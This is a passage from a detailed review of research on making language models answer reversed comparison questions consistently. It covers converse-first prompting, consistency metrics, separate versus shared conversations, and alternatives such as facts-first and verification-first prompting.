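The table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that CCP still significantly outperforms chain of thought. With about the same number of examples, the two methods were equally accurate and differed by 2.3 points in inconsistency. CCP did much better with 26 examples, but chain of thought never had that many. Llama 3 8B on MCTACO was also the combination where CCP had gained least to begin with, so the result may not carry over to TRACIE, where nobody ran this control.

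#### One opposite question or several

Llama 3 8B did better with one opposite question than with several on MCTACO and TRACIE. The researchers cite other work in which adding more contrasting information also hurt performance. The reason may be simpler for TRACIE, where "before" has only one natural opposite, so any further question must either repeat the first or be less relevant.

### Questions with explicit dates

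CCP did not help on two tests in which the model had to work with stated times. The questions in TimeQA are about what was true at a particular time, and those in TimexNLI are about the relation between two time expressions, such as whether a date falls within a period.

| Test and model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, Llama 3 8B | 34.3 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| TimeQA, GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
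| TimexNLI, Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 74.0 | 67.3 |
| TimexNLI, GPT-4o-mini | 86.4 | 90.4 | 90.3 |

CCP was never the best of the three methods, and with Llama 3 8B on TimexNLI it was almost seven points behind chain of thought. Kim and Hwang suggest that these tasks depend on arithmetic, and the way TimexNLI was made supports that. *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions* (2021) describes how a program generated the correct labels from the values of the dates, and reports that older models reached 99% accuracy after training on such examples. If a model has trouble with the calculation, asking the opposite question only makes it repeat that calculation.

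Questions like "Is A older than B?" usually require comparing two dates, so they are more like TimexNLI than like a story about a baseball cap. The measured gains may not extend to them.

Kim and Hwang chose their main datasets for questions that do not depend on dates, but their own Soyuz example depends on the years 1980 and 1984. Some of the TempEvalQA-Bi questions that CCP helped with may therefore have involved dates too, and a breakdown of the results would show whether they did.

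### What the inconsistency metric counts

Kim and Hwang define their metric as the percentage of groups of closely related questions in which at least one answer is wrong, so wrong answers that are consistent with each other still count as inconsistent.

They add that TempEvalQA-Bi directly provides the metric. But Qiu and colleagues, who made that dataset, define inconsistency differently. They count a pair as inconsistent only when the model gives the same yes-or-no answer to both questions, so their figure is the share of contradictory pairs. Their results confirm this. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got both questions right in 67.4% of pairs and was inconsistent in 27.2%. In the remaining 5.4%, it got both questions wrong, and those pairs would have counted as inconsistent if the term meant any error.

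The difference matters because it changes how many consistent errors the published figures imply. Let *e* be the share of wrong answers, *c* the share of contradictory pairs, *w* the share of pairs with both answers wrong, and *I* the published metric. If every question belongs to exactly one pair, then

e = c/2 + w.

If the metric counts any error, I = c + w, and so

w = 2e − I and c = 2(I − e).

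If it counts only contradictory pairs, c = I, and so

w = e − I/2.

Anyone can work out this breakdown from Kim and Hwang's figures, though they do not give it. The table compares direct answers with CCP on TempEvalQA-Bi under each definition.

| Model | Contradictory pairs, if the metric counts only those | Both wrong | Contradictory pairs, if the metric counts any error | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
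| Llama 3 8B | 57.6 → 32.7 | 5.8 → 7.8 | 46.0 → 17.2 | 11.6 → 15.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.7 → 19.2 | 3.6 → 3.1 | 32.6 → 13.0 | 7.1 → 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.6 → 19.6 | 2.9 → 1.4 | 30.8 → 16.8 | 5.8 → 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 2.2 | 13.0 → 3.6 | 7.1 → 4.4 |

The published percentages suggest which definition the researchers used. Because the totals are known (448 questions in 224 pairs), the percentages can be converted back into counts. If the metric counts only contradictory pairs, each of those pairs contains one wrong answer, and every other pair contains either none or two. The number of wrong answers minus the number of inconsistent pairs must therefore be even. It is even in 19 of the 22 results that convert cleanly, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The first definition in the table is therefore very likely the one used for this dataset, whatever the paper's text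 says. Replies that were neither yes nor no could explain the three exceptions.

The main conclusion holds under both definitions. Contradictory pairs fell sharply for all four models, and each model's count of pairs with both answers wrong moved in the same direction under either definition. GPT-4o made fewer errors of both kinds. Llama 3 8B contradicted itself much less but gave two wrong answers slightly more often. Under the more likely definition, those pairs rose from 13 to 17 or 18, an increase too small to mean much after a single run.

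The TRACIE result is more worrying because the dataset is almost ten times as large. If all its questions belong to pairs, the share of pairs that Llama 3 8B got wholly wrong rose from 5.0% with direct answers to 11.3% with CCP. The other definition doubles both figures. Chain of thought alone had already raised the share to 9.0%, so CCP doesn't account for the whole increase. Still, most of the contradictions that disappeared became correct pairs. Contradictory pairs fell by about 35 points, while correct pairs rose by about 29 and wholly wrong pairs by about 6.

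With CCP, the models made fewer mistakes overall on TempEvalQA-Bi, but the remaining mistakes were mostly harder to catch by comparing the answers to the direct and reversed questions. That comparison reveals nothing when both answers are wrong. By the likelier definition, such pairs contained 17% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers without CCP and 32% with it. For GPT-4o the share rose from 26% to 35%, and only GPT-4o-mini showed no increase.

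#### Overlapping events and grouped answers

Qiu and colleagues gave each reworded question the opposite answer to the original. This works when the original answer is yes. When it is no, the reworded question's yes may be wrong, because the two events may have overlapped or happened at the same time. Such pairs are common in ordinary stories. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) labelled every pair of events in 360 narratives and found that only about 79% of the pairs they scored had a clear gap between the two events. TempEvalQA-Bi may have far fewer doubtful cases, since people wrote its questions for this purpose, but in any such case a model is marked wrong for correctly answering no twice. CCP has no step to detect ties or overlaps.

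On MCTACO, the metric is a poor measure of contradictions. A question can have as many as 19 possible answers, several of which can be right, and one mistake makes the whole group of answers count as inconsistent. A model that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would have an error in 65% of groups of ten. A falling figure therefore mostly reflects better accuracy.

### Experiments that are still missing

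None of this proves that the opposite question itself causes the improvement. One test would be to replace it with an unrelated question. Another would be to ask the direct question twice, to see whether repetition alone is enough. Kim and Hwang report neither test. Repeated runs would also help, because some of the differences are small.

Nor did they control what the first answer was. *Written Once, Read Differently* shows how to do it. Its researchers write "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's own answer to a first question, so that the two versions of the conversation differ in one word. They then measure how likely the model is to answer yes to a second question, on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no). The difference is the pull of the first answer:

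κ = log-odds of yes after "Yes" − log-odds of yes after "No".

A positive κ means that the second answer tends to match the first. The paper's questions cover topics such as whether chess is a sport, but the method would also work well with opposite questions. A model that stays consistent with its earlier answer should then have a negative κ. If κ is strongly negative even when the forced answer is false, the first answer may be overriding the evidence.

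*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method and includes one of the controls that CCP lacks. A model answers a maths or coding problem, answers it again with a changed premise, then undoes the change and answers a third time. If the first and third answers disagree, the model starts again. Reaching agreement took 3.97 attempts on average. The control is a prompt that contains solved examples but not the three-step procedure, and the researchers report that the procedure can beat it on problems with altered premises. They also point out a weakness of any check within a single conversation. The model can see its first answer, so when training rewards agreement, it may learn to repeat that answer instead of working the problem out. They suggest using separate conversations where this is a serious risk.

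#### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of CCP on the leading models of 2026, but researchers were still studying the underlying fault that year. In *Temporal Token Matters*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that changing "before" to "after" in a question can still produce inconsistent answers. They traced event ordering to a small set of attention heads, some of which focus on the time words, and improved performance by adjusting those heads' attention. This fits Kim and Hwang's idea that models give the relation word too little weight, but it doesn't show that asking an opposite question corrects the problem.

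Sakhawat and colleagues provide the best figures for recent models. Each model had to fill in a table with the relation between every two events in a story, in both directions, so "A before B" in one cell required "B after A" in another. Among pairs with both cells filled in, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke this rule 0.3% of the time, GPT-6-Luna 6.4%, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite 21.3% and Qwen3.7-Flash 37.6%. All four are smaller, cheaper models, and each wrote both directions in a single response, so it could have copied one from the other. The rates would probably be higher if each direction were asked about in a separate conversation.

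DeepSeek's answers were almost perfectly consistent, but they still disagreed with the researchers' labels in 24.7% of the cells it answered. The researchers also used a program to make each model's answers consistent with as few changes as possible. Accuracy on the cells that a model had answered changed by at most 2.5 points, and depending on the model, only 22% to 55% of the changed answers went from wrong to right. The program can't determine which of two conflicting answers is correct. In CCP the model goes back to the text to choose between them, which may be why accuracy rose along with consistency.

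The same study gives a reason to try swapping the events. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was usually right about which of two events came first when the prompt listed them in the right order. When the prompt listed the later event first, its accuracy on the cells it answered fell to 37.5% or lower. A model this sensitive to the order of items in a list may also be sensitive to the order of names in a question, which CCP's opposite question leaves unchanged. Testing both kinds of reversal on current models would be cheap because TempEvalQA-Bi has only 448 questions, and Sakhawat and colleagues spent $8.84 on their entire experiment.

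## What to do when the two answers agree or disagree

Asking the reversed question in the same conversation as the direct question may improve the final answer, as it did in Kim and Hwang's tests. Asking it in a separate conversation can show that the model's answer is unreliable. The user should choose between these purposes before starting, because agreement between the two answers means much less if the first answer was already in the conversation when the model gave the second.

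### One conversation or two

Suppose a model guesses at random whether A is older than B. In separate conversations, its answers to "Is A older than B?" and "Is B older than A?" will contradict each other half the time. In one conversation, it can avoid every contradiction by giving the second question the opposite answer to the first, but both answers will still be guesses.

A model's earlier answers affect its later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, changing the first answer from no to yes moved the probability of a yes to a different question about the same thing. It moved by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of 22 models, and by 71 points in the other. The direction of the shift also varied. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first yes made a second yes more likely in 12% of question pairs when the prompt described a survey, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant.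 Most of the questions were matters of judgement, so these figures may not apply to reversed factual questions. But they show that two answers in one conversation aren't independent, and that a user can't correct for this by assuming the first answer always shifts the second in the same direction.

A model can also become more confident when its own answer is in the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model's confidence score was 0.21 higher when its initial answer was visible than when it was hidden. Asking "How sure are you?" at the end of the same conversation is therefore a poor check.

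Some checking methods hide the first answer for this reason. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model answers a question, writes and answers further questions to check its answer, then revises it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a version in which the model can't see its first answer while it answers the checking questions, so that it doesn't just repeat its reasoning. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) builds the same separation into training, where the model answers a checking question without seeing its first answer, then uses the result when it answers the original question again.

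There is little evidence that using separate conversations in itself makes checking more accurate. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, put 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had a model look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that the new session also hid the original request, so the comparison changed two things. Reviewing a document is also very different from answering yes or no. The case for separate conversations therefore rests mainly on the reasoning about guesses above.

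### An example with 100 questions

An invented example shows what a reversed question can and can't do. A user asks a model 100 questions of the form "Is A older than B?" There are no ties, and the right answer to half of the questions is yes. The model can answer 80 correctly and defaults to yes on the other 20. The right answer to half of those 20 is also yes, so 10 of its 100 answers are wrong.

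In separate conversations, the user then asks the opposite question, "Is B older than A?", about every pair. The model answers correctly for the 80 known pairs and again answers yes for the other 20. Those 20 pairs all produce contradictions, including all 10 errors. If the user had instead asked the equivalent reversal, "Is B younger than A?", the model would still have answered yes for those 20 pairs, but the check would have flagged nothing because the two answers would have agreed.

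A tempting repair is to flip the answer to the opposite question in each flagged case, which turns 20 yeses into 20 noes. This corrects the 10 wrong answers and spoils the 10 right ones, so there are still 10 errors. Tossing a coin would do just as well on average. (Kim and Hwang's test of flipped answers was disappointing too.)

Now suppose 5 of the 80 answers the model seemed to know come from false beliefs. For example, it may have the wrong date of birth for someone and use it every time. The model has then made 15 errors in total, and neither reversed question reveals these 5.

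| Pairs | Direct answer | Opposite question | Equivalent reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 that the model knows | right | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| 5 with a false belief | wrong | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| 10 unknown, A is older | right by luck | contradiction | no contradiction |
| 10 unknown, B is older | wrong | contradiction | no contradiction |

Setting aside the 20 flagged answers raises accuracy from 85% on all 100 questions to about 94% on the remaining 80. It also leaves the user without answers to 20 questions, half of which the model had got right.

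The example favors the opposite question because the model always answers yes when it has to guess. If it guessed at random, only about 10 of the 20 unknown pairs would produce a contradiction, and about 5 errors would remain among the other 10. Asking each question twice would help, because four random answers are all consistent only one time in eight, which would leave two or three of the 20 pairs unflagged on average. The extra questions wouldn't help if they were asked in a single conversation and the model kept all its answers consistent with its first guess.

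### Acting on the result

A contradiction tells the user to consult a source, to ask for the underlying facts, or to give no answer. It doesn't say which of the two answers to keep. For an opposite question in a separate conversation, the possible results are:

| Result | What it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One yes and one no | no contradiction, but both answers may be wrong | use the answer if a mistake would do little harm; otherwise check a source |
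| Yes to both | at least one answer is wrong | look up the facts or give no answer |
| No to both | a contradiction, unless there is a tie or the relation doesn't rank the pair | rule those out, then look up the facts or give no answer |
| A refusal or "unknown" | the model may lack the facts | look up the facts or give no answer |

**Consulting a source.** Looking up each date of birth is better than searching for the whole comparison. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested models that received passages from Wikipedia along with each question. The passages reduced errors overall, but rewording a question could change which passage the search returned, and this was especially common for questions with unstable answers. If software does the searching, it should use the same documents for both questions. Otherwise a contradiction may come from the search.

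**Asking for the underlying facts.** The user can ask for each date several times in new conversations, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for the film *Puratchikkaaran*. If the date keeps changing, the model is probably guessing. A stable date may still be wrong, but it is easier to check than a yes or a no.

The user, or a program, should then compare the dates instead of leaving that to the model. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B extra training on facts. It then gave the correct positions of all 20 US cities in one set, but compared those positions slightly less consistently than before. The researchers also found responses in which a model was asked about A and B, analysed B first, and then swapped the names in its answer without changing the relation.

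Withholding the 20 flagged answers in the example avoids 10 errors but loses 10 right answers. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A doctor comparing the risks of two drugs would probably accept the loss, but someone playing in a pub quiz might prefer a guess.

#### When both questions are in one conversation

If the model still contradicts itself when it can see both questions, the same rules apply. If its answers are consistent, the final answer is its best guess, but the agreement adds little evidence that the answer is correct. A user who wants to compare independent answers and also use converse-first prompting needs three conversations, two for the comparison and one for the prompting. If the independent answers contradict each other, consistent answers in the third conversation don't remove the doubt.

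The user also shouldn't rely on the model to point out a contradiction. Ordinary software can easily compare the two answers. Lin and colleagues gave models 380 problems about positions on an invented map, each with contradictory information, and told them to say if the information was inconsistent. GPT-4o did so 15% of the time and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, did so 99% of the time. Because every problem was contradictory, the test doesn't measure how often models report a contradiction where there is none.

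### Asking which answers are incorrect

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, studied a different kind of reversal. They gave a model a problem with several candidate answers and asked in one prompt which were correct and in another which were incorrect. One problem was to find the greatest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, but when asked for the incorrect options it listed 9, 10 and 11.

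This reversal is a negation rather than a converse, because "correct" describes a single option and there are no two names to swap. Each option must be either correct or incorrect, so leaving an option off both lists is as much a contradiction as putting it on both. GPT-4 made both mistakes, putting 9 on both lists and 7 and 8 on neither.

Ahn and Yin's score compares X, the options a model calls correct, with Y, the options it does *not* call incorrect. If |X| is the number of options in X, then

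score = 100 × (1 − 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)).

A perfectly consistent model scores 0. In the example, X contains only 9 and Y contains 7 and 8, so they do not overlap and the score is 100.

The researchers tested six models on three sets of mathematical questions, and the average scores ranged from 40 for GPT-4 to 80 for Llama 3 8B. Omissions also raise the scores, so they aren't percentages of contradictory answers. A model that picks the right option out of five but lists only three of the four wrong ones scores 33 without calling any option both correct and incorrect, so a score of 40 can come from fairly small omissions.

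Rewording the prompts changed most scores only slightly, and repeated runs gave nearly the same results, so randomness doesn't explain the scores. Models with higher scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation (a correlation of 0.67). Six models are too few to be sure, but the word "incorrect" itself plausibly contributed to the higher scores.

Ahn and Yin tried two remedies. One showed the model the reasoning behind each candidate answer, and the other added a sentence explaining that incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones. Both lowered GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of school-level problems. Ahn and Yin don't report results for other models, so it is unclear whether the remedies would help a model that handles negation badly.

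They also used the two prompts together to choose an answer, accepting one only if both prompts indicated that it was correct. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers with voting, then with both prompts.

| Question set | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.1 → 56.4 | 54.7 → 56.8 | 26.7 → 26.0 |
| MathQA | 79.5 → 82.0 | 85.3 → 86.6 | 42.6 → 43.0 |
| EquInfer | 36.4 → 37.4 | 33.9 → 34.5 | 16.6 → 16.0 |

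The two stronger models gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points on every set. Llama 3 gained slightly on one set and lost slightly on the others. It was much worse at naming the incorrect options, so its second list was a poor check on its first. The same problem could arise with "older" and "younger" if a model handles one word much worse than the other.

### Repairing many linked answers

A model's answers can contradict each other even when each one agrees with the answer to its reversed question. Suppose a model answers that A was born before B, B before C, and C before A, and answers all the reversed questions to match. No two answers about the same pair of people conflict, but the three claims can't all be true.

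Lin and colleagues look for such loops by asking about every pair in a set, in both orders. For 20 people, that makes 380 questions. A program draws an arrow from the earlier person to the later one for each answer, puts the people in the best order it can find, and counts the arrows that point backwards. With N people,

inconsistency = backward arrows / (N(N − 1) / 2).

A model that always answers "before" produces two opposing arrows for each pair. One of them must point backwards in any order, so the model scores 100%. Finding the best order can take too long for a large set, so the program uses an approximation, which may make the score too high.

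On the birth dates of recent public figures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.05% and Llama 3 8B scored 27%. On older and less famous figures, DeepSeek's score rose to 9.5%, while Llama's stayed at about 26%. All the models are from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also report scores for invented maps and a family tree, but those prompts contained enough information to determine every answer, so the scores are error rates. On the family tree, GPT-4o got 14% of the relations wrong and o4-mini got 2% wrong.

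The researchers offer two ways to turn a contradictory set of answers into a consistent one. The graph method finds groups of people who are connected in loops, chooses an order within each group, and reverses the arrows that don't fit. The energy-based method starts from the other end. It gives each person a position x on a line, so that the people are always in some consistent order, and then moves them to fit the model's answers. For each claim that person i came before person j, the penalty is

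max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ).

If i is at 1 and j is at 3, the penalty is 0. If they swap places, the penalty is 3. The program keeps adjusting the positions to reduce the total penalty. Although the methods work very differently, their inconsistency scores had a correlation of 0.98.

Either method removes every contradiction, but the resulting order may be false. To test this, the researchers took the true positions of the US states, reversed some of the arrows at random, and ran the energy-based method. It almost recovered the true order when few arrows were wrong.

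Random errors are easier to repair than systematic ones because the many correct arrows outnumber them. If a model places someone's birth a century too late, its errors in comparisons involving that person will all be in the same direction, and the arrows may not form a loop. When Sakhawat and colleagues repaired the order of events in stories, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that real errors are often systematic or that the program often changes the wrong answer.

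Adding a few true facts is more promising. If a user confirms that A came before B and B before C, a program can infer that A came before C. The researchers tried this with 51 states, which form 1,275 pairs. To order the states correctly from west to east, they had to supply 14 true comparisons for GPT-4o and 6 for DeepSeek-V3. The program inferred 3 more for GPT-4o and 1 more for DeepSeek-V3, and the models' answers provided the rest.

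These numbers are a best case, since the program used the true order to decide which comparisons to correct. A user who doesn't know the true order could start with whichever person or place appears in the most contradictions. That is a sensible guess at where the errors are, but the study didn't test this method.

### When consistent answers are wrong

Ganesh and colleagues give a medical example of a model answering consistently but wrongly. A pregnant woman has a fever and joint pain, and her doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. Asked to choose a treatment, two versions of Llama 3 8B wrongly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base model changed its answer, but the version trained to follow instructions still chose tetracycline. A consistency check would have detected only the base model's error.

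The same study tested four common methods of detecting errors on three sets of questions, using 16 models. The methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as answers that vary. Their average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and question set. They differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only 6 combinations, none of them on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, so the methods had little uncertainty to detect. The models were fairly small and are now old, but the same problem would arise with any model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

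Larger models may not make fewer consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in 16 responses to the same question. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This gap follows partly from the definition, because the researchers chose the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation.

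Asking the opposite question can catch some errors that repeating the original question misses, such as those caused by a strong bias toward "yes". If the model is consistently wrong under both wordings, the user needs outside information. Another model may help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. But the second model can be wrong too, and the user still has to check a source when the models disagree.

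#### Are more consistent models safer?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that among ten models, the more consistent ones tended to repeat medical mistakes more often. Doctors had confirmed that the mistakes were genuine. To measure consistency, the researchers had each model produce something with a particular property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model would rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then try to answer it. The link remained after they adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam.

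This doesn't mean that making a model more consistent would make it less safe. The study is observational, and the link disappeared within individual models. The concepts a model applied most consistently weren't the ones on which it made the most mistakes. Much of the link also depended on one of the twelve tests, in which a model had to write an incomplete explanation and then recognise it as incomplete.

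A yes-bias may be part of the explanation. In many of the tests, a model counts as consistent if it says yes when asked whether its own work meets the requirement. A model that approves everything would therefore look consistent, as it would with an equivalent reversal. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they haven't fully separated consistency from this tendency to approve. Even so, their results are a good reason not to choose a model for medical questions based on consistency alone.

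#### Can a logically sound answer mislead?

A check can also fail when nothing in the answer is false. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, criticise systems that translate a claim into formal logic and accept it if it follows from verified facts. For example, if it is verified that tariffs for France will go up 10%, it follows logically that tariffs will go up 10% for France or some other European countries. Most readers of that claim would conclude that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the verified fact does not support.

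The argument is about true claims that mislead, a different problem from contradictory answers, but it can still affect how a user words a reversed question. If A is forty years older than B, the correct answer to "Is A at least as old as B?" is yes, yet someone who reads only that answer may think the two are close in age. The wording is useful for handling ties in a check, and the final answer should give the actual ages.

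The best reply to Chan and colleagues is to keep the logical check and add another for misleading wording. They object that a system requiring claims to pass both checks would reject reasonable claims. For example, people who are told that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates naturally accept that it may not, even though this doesn't follow in formal logic. If passing either check were enough, the system would accept misleading claims.

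However, their own proposal adds a second check to the logical one. A language model would list what readers are likely to infer from a claim, and a logic program would lower the claim's score for each inference it couldn't derive. "The Federal Reserve may raise interest rates" would then lose points because readers infer that it may not, so the proposal also penalises reasonable claims, though less severely than rejecting them. Their objection therefore gives little reason to abandon logical checks. It is even weaker against reversed questions, because two contradictory answers can't both be true, whatever readers infer from them.

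## Other ways to get consistent answers

Converse-first prompting takes two or three calls per question and has worked best on questions about the order of events in short texts. Someone comparing two birth dates can use methods that need less computation, and someone who can retrain the model can try to remove its tendency to give contradictory answers.

### Stating the facts before comparing them

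The simplest alternative is to have the model write down the two dates, sizes or places before it compares them. For example, the user can replace "Is A older than B?" with a single call that asks for A's date of birth, then B's, and then which is earlier. Because the answer comes last, the model can't answer yes first and then produce dates to support it.

Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, gives an example where the verdict changed but the facts did not. Claude was asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When it had to answer first, it answered no, then wrote that Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986 but that a prize for a Nigerian is not a prize for Nigeria. When it had to reason first, it cited the same prize and answered yes.

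Putting the facts first in the same response is not always enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave different dates for the same film. It is safer to ask for each date in a separate conversation, without mentioning the comparison, and let a program compare them. If the program stores one date per person, its answers can't contradict each other, either in pairs or in loops (A before B, B before C, C before A). For 20 people this takes 20 questions, instead of the 380 it takes to ask about every pair in both orders.

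The drawback is that one wrong date affects every comparison that uses it without causing a contradiction, so asking for each date more than once is still worthwhile. The method also works only for relations that depend on a value the model can look up or recall, such as "older than" or "south of", and not for relations such as "caused".

Facts-first prompting appears not to have been tested directly on reversed questions, so the case for it is an inference. The closest evidence comes from *SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025), which had models write three questions about a topic, answer them briefly, and then answer the original question, all in one response. The models also received passages from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B gained between 2 and 4 points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three sets of questions. GPT-4o gained 4 points on one set and nothing on the other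 two. Each set had only 200 questions, so a gain of 2 points is four questions. Having the models write ten questions instead of three did not reliably help.

In the researchers' example, the original question is about the nationality of two anthropologists, but the model generates its own questions about their fields of study and the posts they held. Someone comparing two dates already knows which facts matter and can ask for them directly.

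### Answering twice and reviewing both answers

In 2024, many models said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie noticed that the wrong responses always began with the answer, and proposed reflexive prompting, which takes three calls. The model gives its answer before its reasoning in one call and after it in another. In the third call, it reads both responses and gives a final answer.

Xie tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, is the set closest to factual comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The vote combines the answers from the first three columns, so it also takes three calls.

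| Model | Plain question | Answer first | Reasoning first | Vote | Reflexive prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.9 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 69.0 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 63.6 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 63.9 |

On average over all four sets, reflexive prompting was a little under 2 points more accurate than the plain question, but only about 0.1 points more accurate than the vote. The review therefore added almost nothing to a simple count of the answers.

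When the two responses disagreed, the review was right between 39% and 62% of the time, depending on the model and the set. This was usually better than always trusting one order. But when both responses gave the same wrong answer, the review nearly always accepted it. In about 1.3% of cases it gave an answer that neither response had given, and 42.1% of those answers were correct. With a yes-or-no question, the model could give a new answer only by rejecting two that agreed.

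A serious weakness of reflexive prompting is that it does not expose a bias towards yes, the fault that reversed questions address. Both responses answer the same question in the same words, so a model that leans towards yes will probably say yes twice, leaving no conflict to find in the review. Reflexive prompting also takes as many calls as CCP.

Reasoning first can also lead a model away from a correct answer. When Claude was asked "When should you watch out for vampires?" and had to answer before reasoning, it correctly said that vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it acknowledged that they are fictional, but then discussed the folklore and chose "at night".

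### Checking a proposed answer first

A model can also start by checking an answer that someone else proposes, even an arbitrary one. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, call this verification-first prompting. For maths problems, they use a single call with a prompt that proposes the answer 1, says it may be wrong, and tells the model to check it before working out the correct answer.

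They illustrate it with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents. To check the proposed answer, the model supposes that the ball costs $1. The bat then costs $2 and the total is $3, which is wrong. But the model has now written out both conditions, so it is more likely to use both when it solves the puzzle.

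Wu and Yao compared the method with chain-of-thought prompting on models from two families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

| Questions | Gain in accuracy, in points | Extra text written |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4.5 to 12.8 | 46% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 3.2 to 8.8 | 37% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1.0 to 4.6 | 22% |

Accuracy rose for every model on every reported set, though GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a gain of 1 point there is only two questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score on that set also rose to 94.9%, with about 30% fewer errors, a reduction of about four.

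Wu and Yao found a non-negligible number of problems that a model solved with chain-of-thought prompting but got wrong with verification first, especially among the smaller models. Average scores don't show these errors. In one problem, a house's value increased by 150%. The model correctly rejected the proposed answer but then took the new value to be 150% of the old one. Wu and Yao's argument that checking first improves the chance of a right answer assumes that a model will use a condition properly once it has written it down, which the model did not do here. When reliability matters, they suggest accepting an answer only if both methods give it.

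#### Would any preliminary check do?

If checking the number 1 helps with a maths problem, the opposite question in converse-first prompting may not be special. Wu and Yao provide some support for this. It made little difference whether they proposed 1 or 2025, so the benefit came from the checking and not from the particular answer. (Proposing the true answer helped much more, but a user who knew it would not need to ask.)

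However, their explanation applies less well to comparisons. Checking helps when a problem has several conditions and the model overlooks one. "Is A older than B?" has only one condition, and the usual difficulty is knowing the dates. Wu and Yao list missing knowledge among the main reasons the method fails, and they think it explains the smaller gains on GPQA-Diamond. Verification first would probably help less on questions about the little-known films and places that made models contradict themselves than it does on maths.

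A proposed answer to a yes-or-no question has to be yes or no, which is also less neutral than the number 1. Tests of phrases such as "right?" and "maybe?" show that the wording of a proposal can change how often models agree with it. A user could reduce this risk by proposing yes in one conversation and no in another. If the final answer changes with the proposal, the user shouldn't trust it. Wu and Yao did not test yes-or-no questions. Testing the verification-first method on Kim and Hwang's 448 questions about event order would show fairly directly whether the reversal matters.

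Another of Wu and Yao's experiments suggests a change to converse-first prompting. For coding tasks, they had the model write a solution, then check it and solve the problem again in a second call. When the second call included the earlier solution but not the reasoning behind it, Llama 3.1 8B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 81.1% to 90.2%. When the call also included the reasoning and told the model to refine it, the score rose only to 85.9%. A user could likewise pass on the dates from the first answer without the argument, so that a bad argument is less likely to affect the second answer. Nobody seems to have tried this with reversed questions.

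### Comparing the prompting methods

The descriptions of which errors each method can catch are partly inferences from how it works.

| Method | What the model does before its final answer | Calls | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | states the two values | 1, or 2 in separate conversations | an argument that changes to suit the verdict | a false value |
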